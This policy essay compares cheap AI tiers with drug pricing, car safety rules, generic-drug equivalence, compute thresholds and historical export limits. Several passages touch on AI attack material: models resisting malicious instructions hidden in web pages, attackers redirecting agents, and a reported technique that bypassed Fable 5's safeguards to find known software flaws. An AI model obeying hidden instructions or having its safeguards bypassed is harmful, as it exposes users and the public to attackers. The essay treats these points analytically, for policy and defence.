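Drug companies often sell the same medicine for less in poorer countries, and this is the closest precedent for a cheap regional AI plan. *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert et al., 2011) compares these tiered prices with the prices of generic copies. It cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases of HIV medicines in developing countries between 2002 and 2007, which found that the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price for 15 of 18 drugs.

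| Medicine | Tiered price | Generic or rival price | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopinavir/ritonavir (HIV), per year | $500 from 2002 to 2009 | $470 in August 2009 | Abbott cut its price to $440 within weeks |
| Artemether-lumefantrine (malaria), per course | $2.40 from 2001 | $1.00 for a substitute | Novartis cut its price to $1.80 and then to $1.50 |
| Liposomal amphotericin B (a parasitic disease), per vial | $18 in 2009 | $25 in 2008 | The tiered price stayed lower |
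| Cycloserine (resistant tuberculosis), per capsule | $0.14 in 2001 | $0.59 or more by 2011 | Eli Lilly stopped making it in 2008, and the price quadrupled |

Abbott and Novartis kept their prices unchanged for years and cut them when a competitor arrived. Tiered pricing worked better where few patients needed the drug or few factories could make it. The researchers chose the cases, and some of them worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, which campaigns for cheaper generics, so the purchase records are stronger evidence than the individual cases.

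Tiered pricing also left companies to decide which countries counted as poor. Honduras paid $7,775 a year for lopinavir/ritonavir in 2006, about six times as much as Brazil, although its income per person was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil had a bigger market and could credibly threaten to override the patent. When Thailand overrode it in January 2007, Abbott cut its price for a group of middle-income countries from $2,200 to $1,000.

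Later cases fit the pattern. Gilead charged $84,000 for its hepatitis C drug in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan, but generic companies could have sold it profitably for $150 to $300, according to *Profits First, Health Second*. Gilead also licensed six generic manufacturers to make lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, without royalties, and it will cost $40 a year in 120 countries from 2027 (O'Neill Institute, 2025). But the licence leaves out countries with about a quarter of new HIV infections, according to Doctors Without Borders' *MSF supports new agreement to increase access to HIV prevention medicine*.

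The comparison with AI works best for small models. Hosts that compete to serve the same open-weight model resemble generic drug manufacturers, whose prices also leave out the cost of the original research. A poorer country that wants cheap basic AI can therefore gain more by keeping its market open to such hosts than by asking OpenAI for a discount. It should also watch for discounts deep enough to keep rivals out. Abbott held 80% to 100% of the developing-country market for lopinavir/ritonavir while its price was low, and some critics asked whether the low price was meant to keep rivals out.

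Flagship models are more like the tuberculosis drugs. Only Anthropic can supply Fable, so a regional price may be the only way to make it affordable for now. Licensing it to local hosts, as Gilead licensed lenacapavir, would mean handing over the weights, and Anthropic would then lose control of the safeguards it runs around the model.

### Public computers and near-free subscriptions

Governments have started planning to provide access themselves. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and other uses in the public interest. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but under the law its work depends on funding from the legislature. CalCompute is still a plan, so nobody can measure its effect on access.

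The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has made more progress. Since January 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot that has supported hundreds of projects, giving American researchers and teachers computing time, data and some donated access to commercial models. The task force that designed the full programme proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every two months in the first half of 2026, so even the full programme could not have paid to train rivals to the flagship models. It could still fund independent research, including the safety comparisons that need open weights and many repeated trials.

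Other governments buy subscriptions. In the 2025 school year, Estonia began giving secondary-school students and their teachers access to ChatGPT's education version, along with training. Companies also offer free subscriptions on their own. In November 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year to people in India who signed up during a promotion, so the earliest of those free years have just ended. The share of users who then pay, return to the free plan or leave would indicate how much they valued the better tier.

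Good evaluation will take planning. Drug companies started 53 schemes to cut prices in the 2010s, but *Profits First, Health Second* reports that 94% of the evaluations were of low or very low quality, so it is unclear whether the schemes worked. A government that can't supply AI models to every school at once could choose the first schools by lottery and compare their exam results with those at schools still waiting.

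In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced deals for ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year, Claude at $1, and Gemini at 47 cents. These deals give public employees better tools than most of the public has, and they could make the sellers hard to replace. An agency with 10,000 staff that paid $1 in the first year would owe $2.4 million in the second if the price rose to $20 per person a month.

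Under the Robinson–Patman Act, selling goods below cost in one area for a long time may be illegal, especially if the seller plans to recover its losses later, but the Act covers only commodities, not services. General antitrust law covers services, though it requires proof that the price was below cost and that the seller was likely to recover the loss. An agency can protect itself more simply by fixing the renewal price in the first contract and keeping its data and software in a form that works with other models.

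### Telling customers which model answered

A disclosure rule requires the seller to tell customers when they receive something different from what they chose, but does not restrict prices or tiers. In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act already provides the legal basis for such a rule by banning unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice, including leaving out a fact, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice.

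Suppose a customer pays Fable's price for 1,000 contract summaries and the seller secretly uses Claude Opus 5.5 for 100 of them. The customer pays $24 for those 100 summaries, which have a list price of $12. A $12 loss is too small for most people to notice or sue over, but 100,000 such customers would lose a total of $1.2 million.

Outside tests are a poor substitute for disclosure. *API-TAIL*, a method that checks how unlikely an answer would be from the claimed model, often missed substitution when the seller swapped only a few answers. For one host that substituted the previous version of a Qwen model, API-TAIL detected the swaps with 200 ordinary requests 98% of the time when the host swapped a quarter of the answers, but 19% of the time when it swapped a twentieth. Customers of closed models cannot use the method. When disclosure fails, the harm can be more than financial. *Real Money,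 Fake Models* found 17 unofficial resellers in use across 187 research papers. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers tested.

Providers have shown that disclosure is practical. When a safeguard moves a conversation from Opus 5.5 to a weaker model, the Claude apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*). Users can turn off automatic switching, and Anthropic charges for the replacement answer at the weaker model's rate. To make attacks on its filters more expensive, Anthropic also charges for some requests blocked before any answer appears, including those its biology filter stops. A biologist can therefore pay for a harmless question that the filter blocked. For developers who set up fallback on Anthropic's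 servers, the response names the model that answered (Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*).

OpenAI disclosed less when it began moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying users complained that they could not turn the switching off or easily see when it happened.

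A good rule would require a notice with the answer whenever the seller changes the model or deliberately weakens the response, because naming the model is not always enough. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research weakened its answers without replacing the model, so a label reading "Fable 5" would have been accurate but misleading. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had described the limits in a 319-page system card and estimated that they would affect 0.03% of traffic. Few customers read a document that long, and the affected share could have been much larger among AI researchers. Anthropic later apologised and made the limits visible.

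Attackers can also use such notices to learn which requests trigger a filter. The provider can limit this by disclosing that a safeguard intervened without saying which words triggered it.

Usage limits need the same clarity. A proposed class action accuses Anthropic of giving Max subscribers far less than the advertised five or twenty times the usage of a cheaper plan (Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*). Another accuses the AI search company Perplexity of cutting what subscribers could use partway through fixed-term contracts without notice (Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). Both allegations concern facts a seller could state in one line: how much usage the plan includes, over what period, and whether the seller can change it before the term ends.

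### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). In October, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about potential violations of consumer-protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The 50-page demand to each company covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

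None of these reports mentions model switching, and the inquiry seems to have begun with safety incidents. The FTC's request for marketing materials could still lead it to look at switching, since it can examine how companies charge for services and whether they mislead users. It could test a claim about a tier in a way that outsiders cannot for a closed model, by comparing a plan's advertising with the provider's own records of which model answered, at what effort setting and how often a safeguard was triggered.

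However, Section 5 is a slow way to set a standard. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and an order against one company does not bind the others. A law requiring a label on every answer would apply to all providers at once. Providers already have the information for the label because they have to know which model to run.

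## Rules requiring a safety minimum in every version

Governments can require every version of a model, including the cheap ones, to meet a minimum safety standard, as they do for cars and medicines. Labels show customers which model answered, but don't make that model safer. Current AI laws generally don't set a minimum for every version. They focus on the largest models, and a small model trained from one of those may not be covered.

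Sellers have a reason to treat safety as an extra. A company can gain by leaving a feature out of its cheap version if professionals value it far more than casual users do. This applies to many security features. A bank, for example, will pay far more than a student for a record of who opened its files. Other safeguards protect people who aren't customers, and few buyers would pay for a filter that stops strangers from planning an attack with the same model.

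### The cheapest car on sale

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the US government sets safety standards for new vehicles, and nobody may sell a new vehicle that fails them. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some vehicles to check that they do.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was at first found mostly on expensive cars. About 29% of 2006 models sold in the United States had it. NHTSA estimated that it cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles. It also estimated that the system would cost $111 on a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes, or $479 with the brakes included. A 2007 rule required it in 55% of each large carmaker's 2009 models and in all light vehicles by the 2012 model year.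 The phase-in gave carmakers time to redesign their cheapest cars.

Carmakers have sold much less safe cars in countries where the law allowed it. In 2016, two testing organisations crashed the Tsuru, Nissan's cheapest saloon in Mexico, into the Versa, its cheapest in the United States. The Tsuru had no airbags, and its driver would probably have died, while the Versa's driver would probably have had only minor injuries. The Tsuru's design was also decades old, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the law. Nissan stopped making the Tsuru in 2017.

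A safety minimum still allows some versions to be safer than others, just as an expensive car can protect its passengers better than a cheap one that passes the same crash test. An AI rule could require every model that reads web pages to resist a set share of the malicious instructions hidden in them. The regulator would have to update this test far more often than a crash test. Claude Haiku 5.5 resists such attacks far better than Haiku 4.5 did a year earlier, so a minimum that seemed strict in 2025 could be far too easy now.

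### Security logs for customers who paid more

In 2023, hackers based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed because its logs recorded each time someone opened a message, a feature Microsoft included only in its more expensive plans. The top business plan cost $57 per person a month and the one below it cost $36. For a company with 10,000 staff, that was a difference of about $2.5 million a year, although the top plan also included many other features.

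The State Department's warning led Microsoft to the other victims, so one customer's premium logs protected organisations that might never have found the intrusion themselves. This is a good argument for giving such logs to everyone, because a customer deciding whether to pay for them has little reason to consider the benefit to others.

In July 2023, under pressure from the US government's cybersecurity agency, Microsoft announced that it would give standard-plan customers the more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also extended the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days. The change reached all federal agencies in February 2024. A government review board later recommended that all cloud companies provide such logging as standard.

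No law required Microsoft to do this, so persuasion can work, but here it worked only after a serious breach. For AI, the closest equivalent is a record of what an agent did with a user's files and accounts. If a provider sold this record only to large businesses, everyone else would find it harder to discover that an attacker had redirected their agent.

### A warning that depended on an optional display

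The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing intended every aircraft to alert pilots when the sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display of the angle. More than 80% of the aircraft therefore had no working alert.

Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, months after the first deliveries. It judged that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It told airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration only after a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018. A second MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and neither aircraft had a working alert.

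The alert would not have switched that system off, so it might not have prevented either crash. But Indonesian investigators listed its absence as a contributing factor in the first crash, partly because the alert could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after an earlier flight.

Boeing, unlike Microsoft, sold the protection separately by mistake. Testing an aircraft without the option could have caught the mistake, but a written promise that every version has a safeguard would not have. The same could happen in AI if a monitor needs to read a model's reasoning and the cheapest plan turns reasoning off. Evaluators should test every combination of model, settings and plan that customers can buy, or at least those that might change how a safeguard works.

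### Equivalence without repeating every trial

A company must show in clinical trials that a new medicine is safe and effective. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 lets the maker of a generic copy rely on those trials. The copy must have the same active ingredient at the same strength, and its maker must show that it delivers the drug to the bloodstream in the same way.

In the usual study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products at different times. Researchers measure total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration, then divide the generic's average for each measure by the original's. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are proportionally symmetrical, because 1 / 0.80 = 1.25.

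The whole interval must fall within the limits, so a generic can fail even when its average is well inside them. A generic with an average of 95% and an interval from 89% to 101% passes, but one with an average of 90% and an interval from 79% to 103% fails. In a review of 2,070 studies, researchers at the US drug regulator found that generics differed from the originals by only about 4% on average. The regulator sets narrower limits for some medicines where a small change in dose can cause serious harm.

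The shorter procedure helped make generic drugs more common. Before 1984, most makers of generics had to repeat expensive trials. According to the Congressional Budget Office, only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic competitors in 1983, but nearly all did by 1998. Other parts of the law also contributed to this increase.

Similar blood levels are good evidence that a generic has similar effects to the original, because both contain the same molecule. The comparison with AI is weaker in this important respect, since a small model has different weights from its teacher and no single measurement can serve as a proxy for its behaviour. A small model is more like a biosimilar, which is a close but inexact copy of a medicine made from living cells. Regulators have usually required more evidence for biosimilars than for simple generics. The general method still applies to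 AI, which means comparing the model with a version that has passed a full assessment, fixing the limits in advance, and requiring the whole confidence interval to fall within them.

### The European test for a similarly safe model

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a shorter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

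A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how it works and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies, for one type of risk at a time, if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm
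- its scores on short, up-to-date benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error
- no known difference, including in its behaviour or safeguards, could foreseeably make the risk materially greater

A provider whose model qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. It also doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model and to its least restricted version, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

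This resembles the generic-drug rule, but the benchmark condition mainly checks that the new model is no more capable. A small model will usually pass because it is weaker, and it could pass even if distillation had weakened its refusals. Only the condition about known differences covers weakened refusals, and a provider that had not tested for them might not know about them. The code partly addresses this by including differences that are "reasonably foreseen" to matter and by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty. Since experiments have often found weaker refusals after distillation, the Commission could reasonably treat distillation as a reason to test a model's refusals.

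The benchmark condition can also be too strict. Haiku 5.5 scored higher than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one biology test, so under a literal reading it might not qualify for the shorter procedure if either were its reference model. The code lets a provider disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially increase the risk, but it gives no number for "minor" or for a "negligible" margin. Two providers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

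The code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment itself. This rule is worth copying because it appears to stop small safety losses from adding up for newer models. If each model could fail 2 percentage points more often than the one before, the fifth model after the original could fail 10 points more often than the original. Drug regulators avoid the same problem by comparing every generic with the original medicine instead of another generic.

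The shorter procedure also covers a limited set of harms. Its four named risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. Providers must also look for other risks to society, but a weakness that lets an attacker steal one user's email may not count as one.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

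The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. If the unit formed nine teams of four and did only evaluations, each team could complete about 11 a year. Together, they could test about 25 models for all four named risks, which is fewer than the leading companies sell. The office will therefore have to rely mostly on providers' own tests, so the code needs to state clearly what those tests must cover.

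### A student that falls below the threshold

These duties apply only to the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a lower figure, 10²³, helps to identify general-purpose models, which have lighter duties.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on what to count. For a large language model of standard design, it approximates the computing used in training as

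operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Writing a token with a finished model takes about a third as many operations per parameter, so roughly 2 × parameters × tokens written.

Suppose a provider trains a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. It then trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. To get 1 trillion of those tokens, the provider generated 4 trillion with the teacher, which took another 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and discarded the worst three-quarters.

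The Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including any that is discarded, but not the computing used to train the teacher. The student's total is 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. If the teacher had generated 5 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, the total would have been 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

Such a student can keep much of its teacher's ability. DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The student started from a capable Qwen model, and a contest with 30 problems is a narrow test. Still, a student that keeps nine-tenths of its teacher's score on a test of some dangerous skill could need the same safeguards, even if the law treats the two models differently.

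The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data from the count, so if the provider in the example published the teacher's text, the student's total would fall to 1.9 × 10²⁴ without any change to the student. The guidelines also accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, and the student is within 1% of the threshold.

The teacher's training does count if the provider prunes the teacher instead of training a separate student, because the small model then reuses the teacher's weights. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, which should cover quantized versions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's computing for distilled versions too. That is hard to reconcile with the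 explicit exclusion of the teacher's training when the student is trained separately.

Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. These may be a revision, or the date may be a mistake for 2025, so anyone relying on these details should check for a newer text.

A total below the threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption. The Commission can designate a model whose abilities or impact are equivalent, and the Act's criteria for this include the number of users, so it could designate a very popular small model. More small models may also come under the rules because the threshold is getting easier to cross. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed it.

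### What New York and California left out

Section 1420 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

That clause is no longer in the law. The final text, New York State Senate *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model only by the 10²⁶ threshold. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments also removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest thing in the original Act to a safety minimum. MultiState's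 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiations with the governor had replaced much of the Act's text with California's.

California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report on each new frontier model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Section 22757.13 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving other foundation models. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and that it might then need another law.

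Both states count the original training run and later modifications, and neither mentions synthetic data. The table applies the four rules to the student in the example. The cost is based on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Rule | What counts | Student's total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Training plus private synthetic data | 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ |
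| California's SB 53 | Training and later modifications | 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ |
| New York, final text | Training and later modifications | 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ |
| New York, original clause on distillation | Cost of the final training run | $3.3 million | $5 million |

The student model falls below all four thresholds. Even if the synthetic data counted, the model would reach only a tenth of the threshold under the two enacted state laws. Even New York's original clause would not have covered it, though it would have covered a student model with 40 billion parameters trained on the same data.

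Covering the student would not have guaranteed that it was safe. According to an analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans. New York's final Act takes the same approach. In both states, a developer of a frontier model must publish information about the model's risks, but the law doesn't limit how often the model may fail.

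California must review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review must keep the term "frontier model" focused on the most advanced models, so it might not lead to rules for small ones. The Department of Technology could still recommend counting a model distilled from another as a version of the original.

### What testing adds to the price

A safety test costs about the same whether a model sells for 10 cents or $8 per million tokens, so that cost makes up a larger share of a cheap model's price. The next table assumes that a short equivalence test costs $500,000 and a full assessment $5 million, and spreads each cost over one year's sales.

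| Tokens sold in the year | Short test, per million tokens | Full assessment, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $0.005 | $0.05 |
| 1 trillion | $0.50 | $5.00 |

Haiku 5.5 charges 10 cents per million input tokens. At the higher volume, a full assessment would add 50% to that price and a short test would add 5%. At the lower volume, either would make the model uncompetitive. The objection that equal testing would make cheap models more expensive or less common is therefore serious for small developers and for full assessments, but weak for a short test of a popular model from a large company. Higher prices could also make people less safe if they switched to an untested open-weight model.

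A short test need not cost much. Testing both the bare model and the finished product on 1,575 cases for each of the five properties discussed earlier requires 15,750 answers. At 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each, they would cost about $24 at Haiku's prices. Most of the budget would go on skilled attackers, new cases and people to check the judge's verdicts. A regulator could reduce those costs by maintaining a shared, secret set of cases. It could also base the duty on the number of users instead of training computation, so that a new developer would not have to pay before finding customers.

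The short test should also leave out work whose results could not change the safeguards, such as the human trials that Anthropic skipped for Haiku 5.5. But it should always cover refusals and resistance to hidden instructions.

However, a cheaper model could pass an equivalence test even if both versions often failed to refuse harmful requests. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each did so for more than one in seven harmful coding requests. For the most serious harms, a rule should combine the drug regulator's comparison with a fixed limit like those for cars.

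A model that fails one part of the test could stay on the market if the provider added the flagship's filters and the model passed a retest, or if the regulator restricted the uses that the failure makes dangerous. For example, Haiku 5.5 is much easier to attack when it operates a computer through the screen than when it is coding. A rule could bar it from operating computers this way until it improved, while leaving it on sale for coding at the same price.

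## Government limits on who may have the strongest version

A safety minimum improves the worst version on sale. Governments have also restricted the best version, deciding that foreigners or civilians should get a weaker one than Americans or soldiers. Such limits achieve little once people can get something as good elsewhere, and one of them endangered the public 15 years after it ended. In 2026, the US government began to influence who may use the strongest AI models, under a framework it has not published.

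### Encryption weakened for export

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, which companies could not export without a licence. From 1992, the government gave quick export approval to products with 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in North America and a 40-bit version elsewhere. Users had to confirm a North American address to download the strong version, and many Americans settled for the weak one.

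A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. In 1995, a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, finding a 40-bit key would take six seconds on average, and finding a 128-bit key would take about 60 billion billion years.

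Foreign buyers could choose strong encryption from other countries instead of the weak version. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, many of them with strong keys. The same year, a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption of any key length after a single review.

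Many programs kept supporting export-grade keys so that they could still communicate with old software. In March 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker on the network force some connections to use those keys and then read passwords or alter web pages. Renting enough computing power to break one key cost about $100. More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the public website of the National Security Agency (NSA). Logjam, a related flaw disclosed in May, affected 8.4% of the million most popular sites. Both flaws could expose Americans with up-to-date browsers, whose encryption the government had never meant to weaken.

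AI products that pass flagged requests to an older model also keep a weaker version available. Testers should check whether an outsider can trigger the switch and whether the older model is easier to manipulate.

### A blurred GPS signal for civilians

A GPS receiver works out its position from the timing of satellite signals. From March 1990, the US military deliberately varied the timing of the civilian signal, a policy called Selective Availability. Military receivers could remove the error. Civilians could expect a position within 100 metres of the true one 95% of the time.

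The government switched the degradation off on the night of 1 May 2000. At a monitoring station in Kentucky, the radius of the circle that contained 95% of readings shrank from 45 metres to 6.3. For a rescue team looking for an injured walker, that would cut the search area from about 6,400 square metres to 125.

The limit on civilian GPS accuracy had lasted ten years, but many users had found a way around it. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that cut the error to below 10 metres near the coast, so one part of the government was paying to undo the work of another. The military suspended the limit during the Gulf War because many of its troops had only civilian receivers.

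In 1996, President Clinton announced that he intended to stop degrading civilian GPS within ten years, and he required an annual presidential decision on the policy from 2000. By then, the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it worldwide. Government agencies also concluded that ending the policy would have little effect on national security. The armed forces kept an advantage without making the civilian service worse, because they still have their own encrypted signals, which are harder to jam or fake.

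### Satellite images and foreign competition

The US government used to make satellite companies blur their best images. The GeoEye-1 satellite could capture details as small as 41 centimetres, but most customers received images reduced to 50 centimetres. In June 2014, the government let the satellite's owner, DigitalGlobe, sell sharper images, eventually down to 25 centimetres.

Rules adopted in 2020 sort each new system by whether customers can already get comparable images elsewhere.

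| Tier | Who else supplies comparable images | Conditions on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | Basic conditions |
| 2 | Only other US-licensed companies | Must also limit imaging when the government orders it for national security |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, plus temporary conditions at the request of the Defense or State Department |

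The temporary conditions normally last a year, and the government can extend them to three years. In August 2023, the licensing agency removed 39 of them. A company therefore faces the strictest limits only while it is ahead of everyone else. The limits can do the most good then, because blurring an American company's image protects nobody if the customer can buy a sharp one from France.

The same test could work for AI, but with a much shorter deadline. Suppose a government restricts a model at its release, and an equally capable open-weight model appears eight months later. A three-year restriction would hinder legitimate users for another 28 months with little benefit to security. With a review every three months, the restriction would end by the ninth month.

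### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits. The rule almost completely shut out countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Most other countries could each import about 50,000 leading chips by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres.

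Under the cap, a middle-tier country could still have trained a frontier model by putting its whole allowance of 50,000 chips in one place. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, 50,000 chips need 58 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the same threshold. It exempted open-weight models. It did not stop foreign customers from paying to use closed models through an API, so a lawyer in India could have used the same Claude as one in Canada.

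The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody can measure how well the caps would have worked. The administration argued that the rule would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Chipmakers had warned that buyers would turn to China, but Chinese companies could not then supply enough comparable chips. The change of administration probably did more than foreign competition to end the rule.

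Country-based limits have since returned in a narrower form. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the option of replacing the worldwide tiers with controls on places where smuggling was likely, such as Southeast Asia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a similar Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies based in the United States. Data centres also need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. These controls affect who can train or host a model, but not who can pay to query one.

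### Which limits lasted

| Limit | In force | Substitutes | Effect on restricted users | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit export encryption | 1992 to 2000 | Strong foreign products | Eavesdroppers could read their data | No fixed end date |
| Degraded GPS | 1990 to 2000 | Broadcast corrections | Larger errors in position | Yearly presidential decision from 2000 |
| Satellite image tiers | Since 2020 | Determine the tier | Fewer or less detailed images | Temporary conditions expire |
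| AI diffusion rule | Withdrawn after four months | Few | Less computing power | A new administration reversed it |

Substitutes explain part of the pattern. Once users have them, a limit loses its benefit but keeps its drawbacks. The satellite rules loosen as rivals catch up, so they have a better chance of lasting. But officials kept the GPS and encryption limits for years after users had found alternatives, which is a reason to set a review date when a limit is introduced. Four cases, each with its own politics, are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

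The limit that blurred photographs made them less useful to buyers, but the limit that weakened encryption exposed its users to attack. A government could withhold an AI model's ability to develop cyberattacks from most customers without making the models they use easier to attack. But a limit that left foreign customers with models less able to resist hidden instructions would repeat the mistake of export encryption. It could also endanger Americans, since they exchange files and messages with people abroad.

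### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreign nationals living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. A nationality limit that takes effect immediately can force a provider to cut off everyone, because an ordinary account doesn't show its owner's nationality.

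The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic reported that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. If so, the directive removed a product that had substitutes. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

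Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold, and came after customers had started to rely on the models. The article also argued that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge.

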